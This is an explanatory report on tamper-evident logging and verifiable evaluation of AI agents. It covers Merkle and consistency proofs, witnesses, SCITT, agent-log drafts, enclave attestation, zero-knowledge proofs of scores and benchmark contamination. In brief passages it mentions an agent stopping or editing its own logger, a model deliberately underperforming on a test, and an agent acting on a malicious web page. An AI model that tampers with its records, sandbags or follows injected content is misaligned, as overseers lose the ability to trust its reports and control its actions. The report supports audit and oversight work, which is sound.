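If a tree has an odd number of items and a program pairs the last one with a copy of itself, a log of three records A, B, C gets the same root as a log of four records A, B, C, C. Bitcoin's software had this flaw in 2012. In an agent's log, it could hide whether the agent made one payment or two. Certificate Transparency avoids the flaw by moving an unpaired item up to the next level unchanged.

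A consistency proof shows that records have been added to a log without earlier ones being changed or removed. Suppose a regulator saved the root when the log had six records, the last of which showed a failing test, and now receives a root for eight. The operator sends three hashes, n1234, n56 and n78. The regulator checks that node(n1234, n56) equals the saved root and that node(n1234, node(n56, n78)) equals the new one. If the operator has changed record 6, it cannot find three hashes that satisfy both equations without breaking SHA-256.

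In Certificate Transparency, companies called certificate authorities submit the certificates they issue to public logs. These certificates vouch for the keys that websites use for encryption, and a false one can let an impostor pose as a bank. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested. Anyone who has seen a log's signed timestamp for a certificate can later demand an inclusion proof. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, which the IETF published as an Experimental RFC in December 2021, treats a log's inability to provide this proof as evidence that the log has operated incorrectly.

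Certificate logs are only partly comparable to AI logs. Certificates are public, so anyone can read them and spot a bad one. An agent's transcript usually has to stay private, so a public log would contain only hashes. Outsiders could check that entries had only been added to the log, not changed or removed, but they couldn't notice anything odd in the transcripts themselves.

### When a log operator shows two versions

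Even with Merkle proofs, the operator of a log can cheat by showing different versions of it to different people, which cryptographers call equivocation or a split view. For example, the operator could keep two logs of eight records, with record 6 showing a failing test in one and a passing test in the other, and give the evaluator the root of the honest log and the regulator the root of the false one. Both logs are internally consistent, both roots carry the operator's signature, and every proof is valid.

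If the operator shows the evaluator and the regulator different versions of the log, they can detect it by comparing the signed roots they received. Two different signed roots for the same number of records prove that the operator cheated, since only the operator could have signed them. If the roots cover different numbers of records, the evaluator and the regulator can ask for a consistency proof, which the operator won't be able to produce.

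People rarely compare the roots they receive unless someone is responsible for doing so. A witness does this routinely by storing the last root it saw, requiring a consistency proof for each new one, and adding its signature only if the proof is valid. A reader then rejects any root without enough witness signatures.

The number of signatures readers require determines how many witnesses a log's operator must corrupt to get two conflicting versions accepted. If there are n witnesses and readers require k signatures, the two versions need 2k signatures in total, so at least 2k − n witnesses must sign both. Honest witnesses never sign both, so the operator must corrupt at least that many. With five witnesses and four required signatures, it must corrupt at least three. With only two required, it need not corrupt any, because it can show one version to two honest witnesses and the other version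 to another two.

### SCITT

Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) extends the idea of Certificate Transparency to signed statements of any kind. The IETF published it in June 2026 as RFC 9943, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). It is a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track, so it has far more standing than the drafts for agent logs discussed below.

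An evaluator could use it for a test run as follows:

1. The evaluator writes a statement, such as "the transcript of run 0417 has this hash", and signs it.
2. It sends the statement to a transparency service, an organisation that runs an append-only log.
3. The service checks the signature and any further conditions in its registration policy, which it must publish in the same log.
4. The service adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof.
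5. The evaluator attaches the receipt to the statement and sends both to whoever needs them.

A recipient who has the service's public key can check the receipt offline. The sample receipt in the standard comes from a log of eight entries and contains three hashes, like the proof for record 6. The transcript can stay with the evaluator, because the standard allows a statement about a hash when the full data are too large or sensitive to send.

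Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues acknowledge that registration proves who made a statement but not that the statement is accurate, and that an issuer can choose which statements to register. The standard requires each service to show everyone the same sequence but lets the service choose how to ensure this, for example with special hardware, an agreement protocol among several computers, or cryptographic evidence. A receipt from a service without witnesses therefore does not rule out a split view. The evaluator can reduce that risk by registering the same statement with two or more independent services, which the standard permits.

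The standard's examples, such as lists of a program's components, all come from software supply chains. It can cover other material, but it has no format for an agent's tool calls. Sparysh and Verteletskyi list six individual drafts that propose one.

### Three proposals for agents

Like the hash-chained Agent Audit Trail, AGTP-LOG, AIVS and PALA-1 are Internet-Drafts without IETF endorsement. The three protect quite different things.

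*AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026), a draft dated May 26 that expires on November 27, 2026, builds on Certificate Transparency and SCITT. It describes a log for AGTP, a proposed protocol for AI agents. The "governance platform" that registers an agent also runs the log and signs every entry, so the agent can't forge its own history. But the only events the log must accept are an agent's creation, suspension, reinstatement, deprecation and revocation, so none of the repair agent's eight tool calls would have to appear in it.

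The arrangement also shifts trust to the platform, which records its own decisions in its own log. Hood recommends witnesses for anyone who needs protection against a dishonest platform, but leaves the rules for them to a later version. The procedure for registering an agent seems circular, because the log entry must contain the agent's identifier, yet the platform computes that identifier from a document that already contains the receipt for the entry. Hood also wrongly states that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires "cryptographically verifiable provenance".

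In *AIVS* (Stone, 2026), the software that ran the agent packs the whole session into one file, with a hash chain, an optional signature and a small program that checks them. The recipient can check the file without a network connection or an outside service. Stone acknowledges that the public key in the file is "self-asserted" and the times are self-reported, and recommends adding an RFC 3161 timestamp or a SCITT registration for legal evidence. The document is dated September 4, 2026, and is due to expire on March 8, 2027.

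A more serious weakness is that the hash of each AIVS record does not cover the inputs, the outputs or the error message. It covers seven other fields, including the tool's name, the time and the cost. Stone left the outputs and other content out so that software could shorten outputs and redact passwords without breaking the chain. As a result, someone could change the output in record 6 from one failing test to none without changing any hash, and the checking program would still print "VERIFIED: This session proof is intact and unmodified."

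The printed procedure also fails to recompute the session's overall hash from the records. It checks the chain of records and the signature on the overall hash, so a program that followed it exactly would accept a log missing records 7 and 8 alongside the signature for all eight. A careful recipient should use the separately distributed copy of the checking program that the draft offers rather than the one in the file, since a forger could include a program that always reports success.

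In PALA-1, each record has a header of at least 156 bytes that contains a hash of the record's text, and a hash chain links the headers. If someone changes the text, it no longer matches the hash in its header, and changing the header breaks the chain. An auditor can check a million headers without holding a key or reading any of the text, which helps when the auditor has no right to see patients' details. The headers still reveal timings and which component did what.

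The draft dates from September 3, 2026, and expires on March 7, 2027. Sparysh and Verteletskyi wrote it for robots and other devices that have little spare computing power and may never connect to a network. To detect a cut, the device keeps the latest hash in a separate store, such as the operating system's password store. This works against an intruder who can reach only the log, but Sparysh and Verteletskyi acknowledge that it doesn't work against the owner, who controls both places. If the device has a connection, the owner can register the latest hash with a SCITT service or a time-stamping authority. So far the project has tried this only with a SCITT emulator that its own members ran. The evidence for the basic format is better because four people who hadn't written the original software, three of them outsiders at the time, wrote their own versions and reproduced the published test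 results.

| | AGTP-LOG | AIVS | PALA-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main content | An agent's creation and changes of status | Every action in a session | Every event on a device |
| Who signs | The platform that runs the log | The software that made the file, optionally | Nobody signs individual records |
| Outside witness | Planned for a later version | None; timestamp or SCITT recommended | Optional, for the latest hash |
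| What works offline | Checking a saved receipt against a saved root | All of its own checks | Checking the chain, and its end against the local copy |
| Would it expose a changed test result in record 6? | No, the log has no such record | No | Yes, if the owner hasn't rebuilt the chain and the local copy |

For test records, a combination would work better than any of the three alone. A PALA-style chain would cover the full text through hashes, and the latest hash would be registered with an outside SCITT service when the run ends.

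### The Agent Flight Recorder and the case for a blockchain

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built and measured a system that combines most of these methods. Its record of each action has eight parts: the action the model proposed, the verdict of any safety rule, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources the agent had read, the software versions, and any other agent that delegated the task. The record leaves out the model's reasoning text, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it and because the text varies between models.

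The recorder chains the records, and after every 100 it builds a Merkle tree and combines the tree's root with the previous result:

```
R_t = H(M_t || R_(t-1))
```

M_t is the root of batch t. Only R_t leaves the company. The system writes R_t to a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single one can rewrite it. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next value no longer matches the remaining records.

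The overhead is small. On simulated workloads of 10,000 events, the full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, against 20.3 for plain logging, and stored 512 bytes instead of 272. It therefore added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, though the paper's abstract presents the totals as the amounts added. Roughly one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because it closed a batch and the system had to sign a blockchain transaction, but this is still short compared with most calls to a model.

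To test detection, the researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two.

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder records | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Show a second version | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The chain missed changes at one position in ten, the last, because each record stores the hash of the one before it and no record followed the last one. These figures show that the code works, but they are weak evidence of security against a determined attacker. The simulated forger evidently did not recompute the later hashes, since doing so would have hidden a change at any position in the plain chain. The Merkle result likewise depends on the forger not replacing the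 stored roots. The recorder also copies the last item when a tree has an odd number of items, which is questionable because the Bitcoin flaw involved the same practice. Its records carry sequence numbers, which should reveal the copy, but only to someone who checks them.

Bindschaedler and colleagues claim that a blockchain is the only method that lets a neutral party verify a record when the two sides of a dispute never agreed on whom to trust (last row of the table). They estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost only $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself, with ether at $2,500. To get these figures, they measured how much computing work (called gas) each blockchain entry used on a test network and multiplied it by assumed gas prices.

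The experiment didn't test ordinary witnesses, so it doesn't show that they would do worse. The test compared the second version's roots with roots published earlier, so a root saved by a time-stamping authority or a SCITT service would have exposed that version in the same way.

The claim that no prior agreement is necessary is also too strong. A verifier has to know which blockchain address belongs to the company's recorder, and in the paper's scheme the company publishes this address separately, for example in a signed document. A company that ran two recorders under two addresses could anchor a different log with each and later reveal only the address whose log suited it. The other side must therefore have recorded the right address before the dispute, which takes about as much effort as agreeing on a witness. The blockchain doesn't store the log either, so if the company loses or withholds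 the text, the verifier has nothing to compare the hash with. And if the company delays its next anchor, someone has to be monitoring the blockchain to notice.

The one real advantage of a large public blockchain is that it is much harder to pressure than a single witness and shows everyone the same entries. A witness can go out of business, lose its records or come under pressure from one side, and a single time-stamping authority has no duty to compare the versions a customer submits. Several independent witnesses in different countries would provide much of the same protection, but someone has to recruit them and keep them running.

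Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a transparency log or a time-stamping authority may be cheaper and simpler for parties who have already agreed on an auditor. This describes most testing of AI systems, where the evaluator and the provider sign a contract before the first run and can name two or three witnesses in it. A public blockchain is a reasonable choice for two companies whose agents deal with each other without a contract, provided each company saves the other's recorder address when the agents first connect.

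## How to show that a record was complete and genuine when captured

Hash chains and witnesses protect a false or incomplete record just as well as a true one. If the software that ran the repair agent never wrote record 6, every later check would still pass. Careful recording can expose such omissions, and special hardware or mathematical proofs can link a test score to the model and code that produced it.

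### Recording from outside the system

An agent with command-line access can often stop a logging program or edit its files if the agent and the program run under the same account on the same machine. The logging program should therefore run somewhere the agent has no permission to write. One suitable place is a tool gateway, a program that every tool call must pass through. The gateway records the command it received and the result it returned, so the record doesn't depend on what the agent reports about either.

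A single recorder can still miss events without anyone noticing. Capturing the same activity at several points and comparing the logs, which engineers call reconciliation, helps reveal these gaps. For the repair agent, the model server can log the tool calls the model requested, the gateway can log the calls it carried out, and the network can log the connections the agent's machine opened. Shared identifiers show which entries belong together, and someone has to explain any that don't match.

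| Model server | Gateway | Network | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 calls | 7 calls | Nothing unusual | The gateway lost a record, or a call bypassed it |
| 8 calls | 9 calls | Nothing unusual | Something other than the model sent a command, or the model server lost a record |
| 8 calls | 8 calls | 40 unexplained connections | A script that the agent started made requests of its own |

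Many mismatches will have innocent causes, such as a call that timed out and ran again, so the gateway should also record refusals and failed attempts. Reconciliation offers little protection if one company runs all three recorders, because that company can make the logs match. An outside party, such as the operator of an external service that the agent called, should keep at least one of the logs.

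Each recorder should also number its records. If the gateway's log jumps from 5 to 7, a reader can tell that record 6 is missing without checking a second log. The recorder has to assign the number before the record enters any queue or connection that might drop it, because a database that numbers records on arrival will produce an unbroken series even if some records never reach it. Numbering doesn't reveal records missing from the end of the log, so the log also needs a closing record.

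Timestamps matter most when an investigator compares logs from different machines. If the gateway's clock runs ten seconds fast, a test that took 3.8 seconds will seem to start after the model received its result. The machines should take the time from a common source and log how far their clocks have drifted, so that the investigator knows which time differences are too small to establish the order of events.

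The most direct test of completeness is to send a known number of events and count how many arrive. If an operator sends 1,000 labelled tool calls and finds 990 in the log, the system lost 1 per cent. If all 1,000 arrive, the loss rate is probably below 0.3 per cent, since at that rate the chance of losing none would be only about 5 per cent:

```
(1 - 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05
```

This calculation assumes that losses are independent and that the system treats test events like any others. Losses often come in bursts when a system is busy, so the operator should run the test at peak load.

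### How one audit ledger performed under load

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, ran a test of this kind on an audit ledger for agents. In Jing's design, a policy gate approves or refuses each action an agent proposes, a separate program carries out the approved ones, and an auditor reviews the ledger. The agent can't write to the gate, its rules or the ledger.

When actions ran one after another, the ledger contained every step of every action. It lost 9.66 per cent of records when two programs wrote to it at the same time, 21.93 per cent with four and 31.32 per cent with eight. It also contained 12 "torn" lines. Jing added a lock that lets only one program write at a time and a command that forces each record onto the disk. The ledger then lost no records with up to eight writers, in five repetitions of each setting, but each write took about 4.5 times as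 long.

Evaluators often run many attempts in parallel, so they could lose records in the same way. Jing also found that the software silently skipped damaged lines when it read the ledger, so a separate check has to count those lines.

The ledger also slowed as it grew, because the software searched it line by line. At 50,000 lines, finding a recent record took 164 milliseconds and finding the oldest took 676. Reading backwards from the end cut these times to 0.83 and 228 milliseconds. Jing estimates that a system making a few hundred decisions a day would reach 50,000 lines within a month or two. Part of the slowdown in longer trials came from the measuring software, which read the whole ledger to retrieve its last record.

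The exact figures are weak evidence about other ledgers, because they come from one researcher's preprint about his own software on one Windows computer. But the ledger that lost almost a third of its records with eight writers had looked complete in the ordinary test, which is a good reason to test every recorder under load.

### Trusted execution environments and remote attestation

Even with an independent recorder, an outsider must trust whoever runs it. A trusted execution environment, which some products call an enclave, reduces the need for that trust. It is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates and encrypts so that the machine's operator can't read or alter what runs inside.

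Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what the enclave is running. RFC 9334, an informational IETF document from January 2023, defines the roles. An attester produces signed evidence about its own state, a verifier compares that evidence with expected values, and a relying party uses the verifier's conclusion to decide whether to trust the machine.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use Amazon's version, AWS Nitro Enclaves. As the enclave starts, the hardware measures (hashes) the firmware and the software image it loads. A secure chip signs these measurements with a key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. The signed report can also include data from the running program, such as a new public key. Before sending anything secret, a verifier should check that:

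1. The signature is valid under the hardware vendor's public key.
2. The measurements match a software image it trusts, ideally one that it can rebuild from published code.
3. The report is new, for example because it contains a random number the verifier has just sent.
4. The report contains the public key that the verifier is about to use to encrypt its data.

If a machine uses a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large models, a verifier needs evidence about both the GPU and the main processor. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a setup in which Intel's tools attest the main processor and an NVIDIA service attests an H100 GPU, so the verifier has to trust both companies.

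### Attestable Audits

Schnabl and colleagues designed their system for a provider that won't reveal its model's weights and an auditor that won't reveal its test. Each party checks the enclave's report, encrypts its material and uploads it. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall score, with a signed statement linking that score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test questions. The statement goes into a public log. If the provider later also serves the model from an enclave, users can check that each reply came from the model that earned the score.

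The researchers tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), a summarisation test and ToxicChat. To fit the model into the enclave's memory, they quantised it, storing its weights less precisely, with 4 bits each. It scored 51.4 per cent on MMLU, against 58.9 per cent for a 16-bit version on a GPU, though a difference in context size also affected the comparison. The system can prove that the quantised version came from the full model, but not that the two would get the same score.

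Running the test cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, a ratio of about 48. The paper's summary gives a ratio of 21.7, but that matches the ratio between ordinary processors without an enclave ($2.61) and the GPU. Working without a GPU therefore raised the cost about 22-fold, and the enclave roughly doubled it again.

Schnabl and colleagues estimate that a version with suitable GPUs would probably cut the overhead to about five times. Newer measurements suggest that the hardware penalty could be far smaller. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that protected mode reduced throughput by 11.5 to 20.2 per cent when an H100 handled several requests at once. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) claims nearly the same performance with and without protection on NVIDIA's next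 generation of chips, after changes to software and settings. Neither paper measured a complete audit. Ordinary processors can also run models larger than the 8-billion-parameter one, since Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran one with 70 billion in Intel's environments.

Schnabl and colleagues cite published attacks on hardware isolation that used patterns in encrypted memory, malicious interrupts, and memory modules that made two addresses point to the same memory location. An attacker who extracted the signing key could sign an attestation for a test that never happened. Schnabl and colleagues note that verifiers can stop accepting a software image once someone finds a flaw in it, but this helps less if the flaw is in the chip. They also suggest running the same audit on several vendors' hardware, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. This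 makes leaks more likely, however, because breaking any one of the enclaves would expose the model and the test.

The design also leaves two gaps in the record. First, it releases only a score, so nobody outside can see whether the model refused questions or the scorer made mistakes. The test code could fix this by producing an encrypted transcript and including its hash in the signed statement. Second, the machine's operator can block an unwelcome result from leaving the machine, since the design doesn't cover attacks that only stop the service. The auditor has to upload the test for every new run, so the auditor can count the runs it started and ask about any without a published result.

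### Zero-knowledge proofs of test results

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied this to test scores. For a test with N questions, the provider proves that it knows secret weights W such that

```
hash(W) = h
f(x_i, W) = y_i     for every question x_i
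score = (number of correct y_i) / N
```

Here h is a hash the provider has published, f is the model's computation and y_i is its answer to question x_i. The provider can publish the answers, or use more computation to keep them private and prove only the score. A user who later doubts a reply can ask for a proof that it came from a model with the same hash. The proof hides the weights but reveals the model's general architecture.

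*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how such proofs work. The provider rewrites the model's computation as arithmetic on whole numbers modulo a prime and commits to the weights and all the intermediate values, so it can't change them later. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, which consists of long sums. A method called sumcheck verifies a sum of 2^n terms in n rounds, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the provider must answer with a simple polynomial that fits its previous answer. A provider that started with a wrong total will almost certainly fail. For functions that are awkward to write as arithmetic, such as square roots, the provider shows that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

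Producing a proof takes much longer than running the model, but the time needed has fallen quickly. In 2024, South and colleagues needed about 46 minutes to prove one token from a language model with only 250,000 parameters. At that rate, 500 questions with one-token answers would take 16 days on one machine. *Sable*, which Solberg (2026) built for the company MoonMath.ai, proves 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Proving 500 questions and answers of that length would take about 13 hours and cost $32.

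*zkLLMPoT* (2026) is closer to an audit, because it aims to prove how well a committed model performs on inputs the auditor chose. It added up the times of individual operations measured on synthetic data, rather than timing a complete audit of a real model. Hardware and security levels also vary between the systems below, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model | Time to produce the proof | Main limitation |
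|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds per token | Needs a 219-gigabyte key |
| zkLLM, as reported by Xia and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Proves one pass through the model, not a whole reply |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for 512 tokens | Covers only some operations |
| FlashProve (Anthropic), as described by Solberg | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token window, in batches of 24 | By default, checks only one output token per window |
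| Solberg's Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Does not hide the weights |

Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits models with published weights, but an evaluator could repeat the test on those. Repeating it would also be much faster, since a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Solberg responds that anyone can check a proof at any later time without the weights, trusting only cryptographic assumptions and not a chip maker. FlashProve hides the weights, but a truncated reply still passes its check as if it were a complete, shorter one.

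These systems also have a further limitation, because they run their proofs on a whole-number copy of the model, which can behave differently from the original. They use a copy because models normally use floating-point numbers, which take a great deal of computation to handle in a proof. Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, estimate that proving just the main matrix multiplications in one of a 14-billion-parameter model's 48 blocks would take 34 hours for a single token, compared with 95 seconds using whole numbers. In one configuration, rounding increased Llama 8B's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, more than a thousandfold. Using a finer table for one function almost eliminated the increase.

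Solberg found that the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. Whole-number versions of two other models had test scores within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. These results are encouraging, but a proved score applies only to the whole-number copy. If the provider serves the original to customers, someone has to test how closely the two agree.

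Some checks require less computation but give weaker assurance. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to all of a model's intermediate values and reveals only a sample for checking. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM needed 388 seconds for its full proof. A sample can miss a change elsewhere in the computation, so the method is better suited to frequent spot checks than to a single score that a regulator will rely on.

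### When the test itself is wrong

An enclave or a proof can confirm that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, but the test may be flawed. If the scoring code marks correct repairs as failures, the enclave will sign the wrong score. If a model deliberately underperforms, the attestation will be valid but the score will understate what the model can do. South and colleagues accept that a verified result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Schnabl and colleagues have the auditor and the regulator agree on the test beforehand, which gives the regulator a chance to find mistakes. Because the signed statement identifies the exact code, anyone who discovers an error later can tell which scores it affected.

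Attestation is also a limited guide to what a system will do after the check. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that attestation-based credentials authenticate the container and not its content. An agent can read a malicious web page an hour after the check and act on it without any change to the software that the chip measured.

Tests of agents have another weak point. Some of the text a model reads comes from its tools, and a proof can show how the model responded to that text but not that the text was genuine. Someone could replace the failing test result in record 6 with "all tests pass" before the model sees it, then produce a valid proof of the model's response. Running the tools inside the enclave would prevent this for the repair agent, which needs only a few files and a test program. An agent that uses live websites would still need an independent record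 of what those sites returned.

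## Keeping test material secret

An enclave can attest a score that reveals little about a model's ability because the model had access to the answers. The provider may have trained the model on web pages that contained the test, which researchers call contamination. An agent may also find the answers during the test. If the faulty program in the repair agent's task comes from a public project and the agent has web access, it can copy the project's own fix.

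Suppose an agent can solve a share p of the tasks unaided and knows the answers to a share c. If the leaked tasks are of average difficulty and the agent always uses what it knows, then

```
score = c + (1 - c) × p
```

On a 100-task test, an agent that can solve 40 per cent of the tasks and has the leaked answers to 20 tasks scores 52 per cent. Evaluators can't subtract the extra 12 points, because they rarely know how much of the test has leaked.

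An AI system can score much higher on a task when the task is known in advance. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games in which the player must work out the rules and goals. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes an experiment with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a known game, with hand-written supporting software, and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. The help came from people rather than training data, but a score on the known game alone would have been just as misleading.

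### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug report and the unrepaired code, and hidden tests check its fix. The projects are public, so the original fixes are too. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

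To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the task description, the original fix and the tests, and it could change its approach after each reply. All three models reproduced details of some tasks:

- GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition added in one fix after seeing a short piece of the bug report.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another fix word for word.
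- Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced details of its description and fix.

This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks in training. GPT-5 could have given answers away in its questions, but OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases, and people reviewed the published examples. The audit doesn't show how many of the 500 tasks each model had seen, or how much seeing them raised its score.

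The audit's best-known figure, 59.4 per cent, is the share of examined tasks in which engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions. OpenAI had them examine 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix, and in 18.8 per cent they checked for features that the description never mentioned. Because OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for o3, the rate for the whole benchmark could be much lower.

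Faulty tests increase the advantage a model gains from contamination. One task's tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning text, GPT-5.2 mentioned that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software, which an equally skilled programmer who had never seen the project would not know. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

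OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, whose 1,865 tasks come from public, held-out and commercial code, according to the software company Tessl. OpenAI's checks found fewer and milder signs of contamination in it, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise*, estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, which suggests that protecting a test from leaks isn't enough to make it a good one.

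### What each protection stops

The simplest protection is a held-out set, which the evaluator never publishes. Evaluators who do publish their tests can add a canary string, a long random sequence that appears nowhere else, to every file. A provider can then search its training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. If a model can later complete the string from its first few characters, its training data probably included a marked file. OpenAI recommends strict filtering for these strings and password protection for published test files.

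| Protection | What it stops | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out set | Training on published copies | Leaks while the evaluator is using the set |
| Public, semi-private and private sets | Exposure of every task at once | Leaks from the semi-private set, which providers' servers process |
| Marker string | Accidental training, if the provider filters for it | Copies without the string, and providers that ignore it |
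| Encryption of published files | Automated collection by web crawlers | Someone decrypting the files and posting them |
| Replacing items | Continued use of leaked items | Leaks of the new items |
| Access list | Casual copying within an organisation | Disclosure by someone on the list |

Marker strings and encryption work best against accidental use of test items in training. A blogger who discusses a question will probably copy it without the string, and a published password only keeps out software that doesn't use it. Replacing items works even if nobody knows whether the old ones leaked. However, the new set may be easier or harder, so the evaluator needs to run some models on both sets before comparing scores across years.

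Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the evaluator has changed the test. The evaluator can let them check by publishing the root of a Merkle tree of the test items before the first run and later revealing individual items with inclusion proofs. The evaluator needs to add random data to each item before hashing it, because a hash alone protects short questions poorly.

These measures do not prevent a provider from training a model on similar tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, against a previous record of 7.8 per cent. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports much smaller gains on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional game before making a move, but scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar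 way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on games of the same type. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one weak result could be an isolated setback, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games.

The evidence is inconclusive, and none of it shows that Anthropic trained on the secret games themselves. It does suggest that evaluators should also try a test whose format providers haven't seen. As is usual with private tests, outsiders can't examine Witness's games to see whether they are fair.

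### How ARC Prize divides its tasks

Most leading commercial models run only on servers that the provider or its cloud partners control, so an evaluator has to send the test questions to those servers. Encryption protects the questions in transit, but the server must decrypt them before the model can process them, and they may then enter the provider's logs. The evaluator can withhold the answer key, but a provider that stored the questions could work out many of the answers.

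ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI tests, divides its tasks into public, semi-private and private sets to limit who can see them. Anyone can download the public tasks. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models through their providers' servers, and only a few trusted parties can see the private set. The second version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, has 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). One full run on the semi-private set therefore exposes all 120 tasks to the model's provider.

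ARC Prize requires every provider it tests to store none of the questions or replies, a policy known as zero data retention. It also signs confidentiality agreements where they apply and keeps web search off, because a model's searches could spread the questions. ARC Prize acknowledges that some leakage is still possible, and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

Scores can also leak information, because an entrant who can submit repeatedly could change one answer at a time and see whether the score rises. For its 2025 contest, ARC Prize (2025) therefore planned to score entries on the private set only once, after the contest closed. Teams also had to publish their solutions before receiving their official private scores.

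To spot leaks, ARC Prize compares scores on the public and semi-private sets over time. If models once scored much higher on the public set and the gap then narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. This warning sign becomes less useful as models improve, because two scores near 100 per cent will be close whether or not tasks have leaked. Several models had reached 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 by November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

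Chance also matters with so few tasks. For a system that solves half of all such tasks, the standard error of its score on 120 randomly chosen ones is

```
sqrt(0.5 × 0.5 / 120) ≈ 4.6 percentage points
```

When ARC Prize verifies an outside team's ARC-AGI-2 entry, it expects the public and semi-private scores to be within 3 points of each other. An honest team's entry could show a larger gap by chance, so such a gap is a reason to investigate rather than proof of cheating.

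### When a provider insists on keeping the questions

Anthropic keeps prompts and replies from its most capable models for at least 30 days by default because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, according to its *Covered Models*. This retention conflicts with ARC Prize's policy. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and that some evaluators withheld their unpublished questions.

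By November, ARC Prize had listed Fable 5 scores of 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but none on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic has introduced a temporary zero-retention option for eligible customers, which may have made the first two tests possible, although ARC Prize gives no explanation on its results page.

Each policy is reasonable on its own, but together they can leave the public with less independent evidence about the models that most need testing. Anthropic also plans to let organisations keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control, and will phase this in from autumn 2026. If evaluators could use this option, they would keep control of the stored questions, though Anthropic's automated systems would still process them.

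### FrontierMath and OpenAI's access

A provider can also obtain a test by paying for it. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, without disclosing that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch AI disclosed the funding on December 20, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 per cent on the benchmark.

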